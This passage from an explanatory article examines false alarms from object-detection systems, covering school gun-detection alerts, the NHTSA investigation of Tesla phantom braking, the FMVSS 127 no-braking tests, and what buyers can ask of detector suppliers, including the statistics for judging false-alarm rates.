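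The county's schools have 7,000 cameras. If the lawyer's figure is right, each camera averages one false alert about every 19 months. If each supplied one image per second around the clock, about one image in 50 million would cause a false alert. The lawyer did not say whether he was counting alerts before or after the monitoring staff checked them, so their checks may account for part of this low rate. Even with a tiny error rate per image, a system can still send somebody a false report of a gun every two hours.

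The 90% confidence score was not a good reason to trust the alert. If 99% of all alerts are false, nine in ten alerts with that score can be real only if such high scores are very rare. People who receive an alert may still read the score as the probability that there is a gun. Telling them what share of earlier alerts with similar scores were real would be more useful.

### Cars that brake for nothing

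In the cases above, people could look at the image and see what the program had misidentified. Unexpected braking in cars is harder to explain because the driver sees a clear road and usually can't find out what the car detected or which sensor was responsible.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It opened the investigation in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, nearly all of them from Tesla's own records. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. NHTSA identified no collisions.

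Two findings suggest that the cameras were the cause. Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road, which cameras can record but radar can't. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was also consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A detector that mistook a shadow for an obstacle would explain both findings.

But NHTSA did not establish a cause. Shadows are common on sunny days, so drivers would often see one nearby even when the car braked for another reason. The complaints also concern cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which set speed using more than an object detector's output. To trace an event to a false detection, investigators would need the camera images and a record of what the detector reported just before the car slowed.

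The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often the problem occurred. NHTSA notes that complaints rose and fell with publicity, including news of the investigation itself. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but drivers may also have become less likely to complain. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger to drivers, but it says it has not ruled out a defect.

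There is less evidence for heavy trucks. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026) reports that truck drivers have blamed false braking on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails along curves. A guardrail is a real object, and the system may detect it correctly but wrongly judge it to be in the truck's path. An overpass also reflects radar, so a driver can't tell whether the shadow or the structure triggered the brakes. NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026, and nothing published so far traces the braking to a camera.

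### What the US braking rule tests

NHTSA has also written a rule that limits false braking. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. The text in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, also contains two daylight tests in which a car travelling at 80 km/h should not brake.

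- **Steel plate.** The car drives over a flat steel plate of the kind that road workers lay over holes. It measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 millimetres thick.
- **Gap between cars.** The car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles that are 4.5 metres apart.

The tester runs each test once without touching the brake pedal and once while braking. The car fails if its automatic braking slows it by at least 0.25 g more than the driver's own braking would. At 0.25 g, a car loses about 9 km/h (5.5 mph) every second. A Tesla that lost 15 mph in two seconds, in the middle of the range that drivers reported, would have slowed at about 0.34 g. The rule allows testers to leave adaptive cruise control on, so a car that slowed this sharply for the plate under cruise control would presumably fail too.

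Of the tests in the rule, the steel plate comes closest to checking for false detections on a surface. It may be harder for radar than for a camera, because steel reflects radar strongly. The gap instead tests whether the car can recognise that the dummy vehicles, which are really there, aren't in its way.

Neither test covers the conditions that drivers complained about. The road must be dry and even, with no large cracks or loose pavement. The tester may not drive under bridges or signs, in rain or fog, or towards or away from a low sun. These limits make results repeatable across test tracks. But they also exclude overpass shadows, glare and reflections on wet roads, so a car could pass both tests and still brake regularly for shadows.

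The tests also include too few runs to show that false braking is rare on the road, though they can catch a car that routinely brakes for steel plates. If a car passes all ten runs over the plate, its true rate of false braking there could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

A stricter limit on false braking could also lead to more deaths. A manufacturer can reduce false braking by requiring stronger evidence before the system brakes, but the car may then brake too late for a real pedestrian. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Current cars already have trouble braking as the rule requires. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models didn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

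The rule is due to apply to most manufacturers from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to postpone this to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the title, the delay will take effect only if NHTSA adopts a final rule. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers, which could support testing more than two scenes. A car industry association has challenged the rule in court, but the case was on hold as of April 2026.

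### Deliberate false alarms

The photographs in NAO and COCO-FP show that ordinary, unaltered scenes can trigger false detections. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2019) showed that deliberate background changes too slight for people to notice can also make detectors report objects that aren't there.

An organisation that relies on a detector should therefore consider what would happen if somebody deliberately caused false alarms. The alarms could occupy guards, send police to the wrong place or lead staff to ignore a camera. A sudden run of false alarms is worth investigating, even though the cause will usually be something like a new light or an overgrown bush. If an alarm can lead to a costly or dangerous action, the system should also require evidence from another source, such as a door sensor, a second camera or a report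 from someone at the scene.

### What to ask for before using a detector

A buyer should first ask for a test on object-free footage from the place where the detector will work. Results from elsewhere can mislead, as they did in the aerial searches for missing people. The footage should come from the cameras that will be used, in their final positions, and cover night, rain, low sun and headlights. Someone has to confirm that it contains no real targets.

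A buyer should ask for the number of false alarms per hour on each camera, at the threshold the system will use and after it has merged repeated detections. An average over all cameras is not enough, because it can hide one camera pointed at a window that causes many false alarms. The buyer should also ask what the supplier counts as a false alarm, since the colonoscopy studies show how much the definition matters.

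The length of the footage limits what the test can show. If a detector raises no false alarm in T hours, then with 95% confidence

false alarms per hour < 3 / T

A test of 300 hours without a false alarm supports a claim that the camera averages less than one every 100 hours, or about 1.7 a week. Showing that it averages less than one a month would take about three months of footage without a false alarm. This calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently. If they come from a shadow that appears only in winter, three months of summer footage won't reveal them, so a few days from each season may be more useful than many similar days in a row.

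The same test should include real targets to show how many the detector misses. For a security camera, staff can walk through the scene at different times and distances and record how often the detector finds them at the same threshold.

The buyer should then work out who will check the alarms. If each of 7,000 cameras raised 315 false alarms a year, together they would raise about 252 an hour. At 30 seconds each, two people would have to check them day and night without a break. If the buyer can't pay for that, staff will probably rush the checks, or alarms will go out unchecked.

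Where an alarm can lead to force, an arrest or an evacuation, nobody should act on it until a trained person has checked the video and confirmed the alarm. The system should send the alert only to these reviewers until they confirm it. If an alert has already reached other people and is then cancelled, the cancellation should block or visibly mark the original for everyone who received it, so that nobody later mistakes it for a current one. The buyer can also test this process by sending harmless false alerts through the whole system and recording how many the reviewers approve and whether every cancellation arrives.

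A car at 80 km/h travels 22 metres in a second, which leaves no time for such a check, so the decision to brake has to be automatic. A regulator could instead ask manufacturers for the number of false braking events per million kilometres on public roads, with the camera images and detector output from a sample of them. Investigators could use the images to determine how many of the sampled events began with a false detection. The regulator could also add shadows, wet patches and road repairs to the track tests.

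Buyers and regulators should repeat their tests after a software update, a camera move, or a change in the scene, such as a new street lamp or a freshly painted wall.
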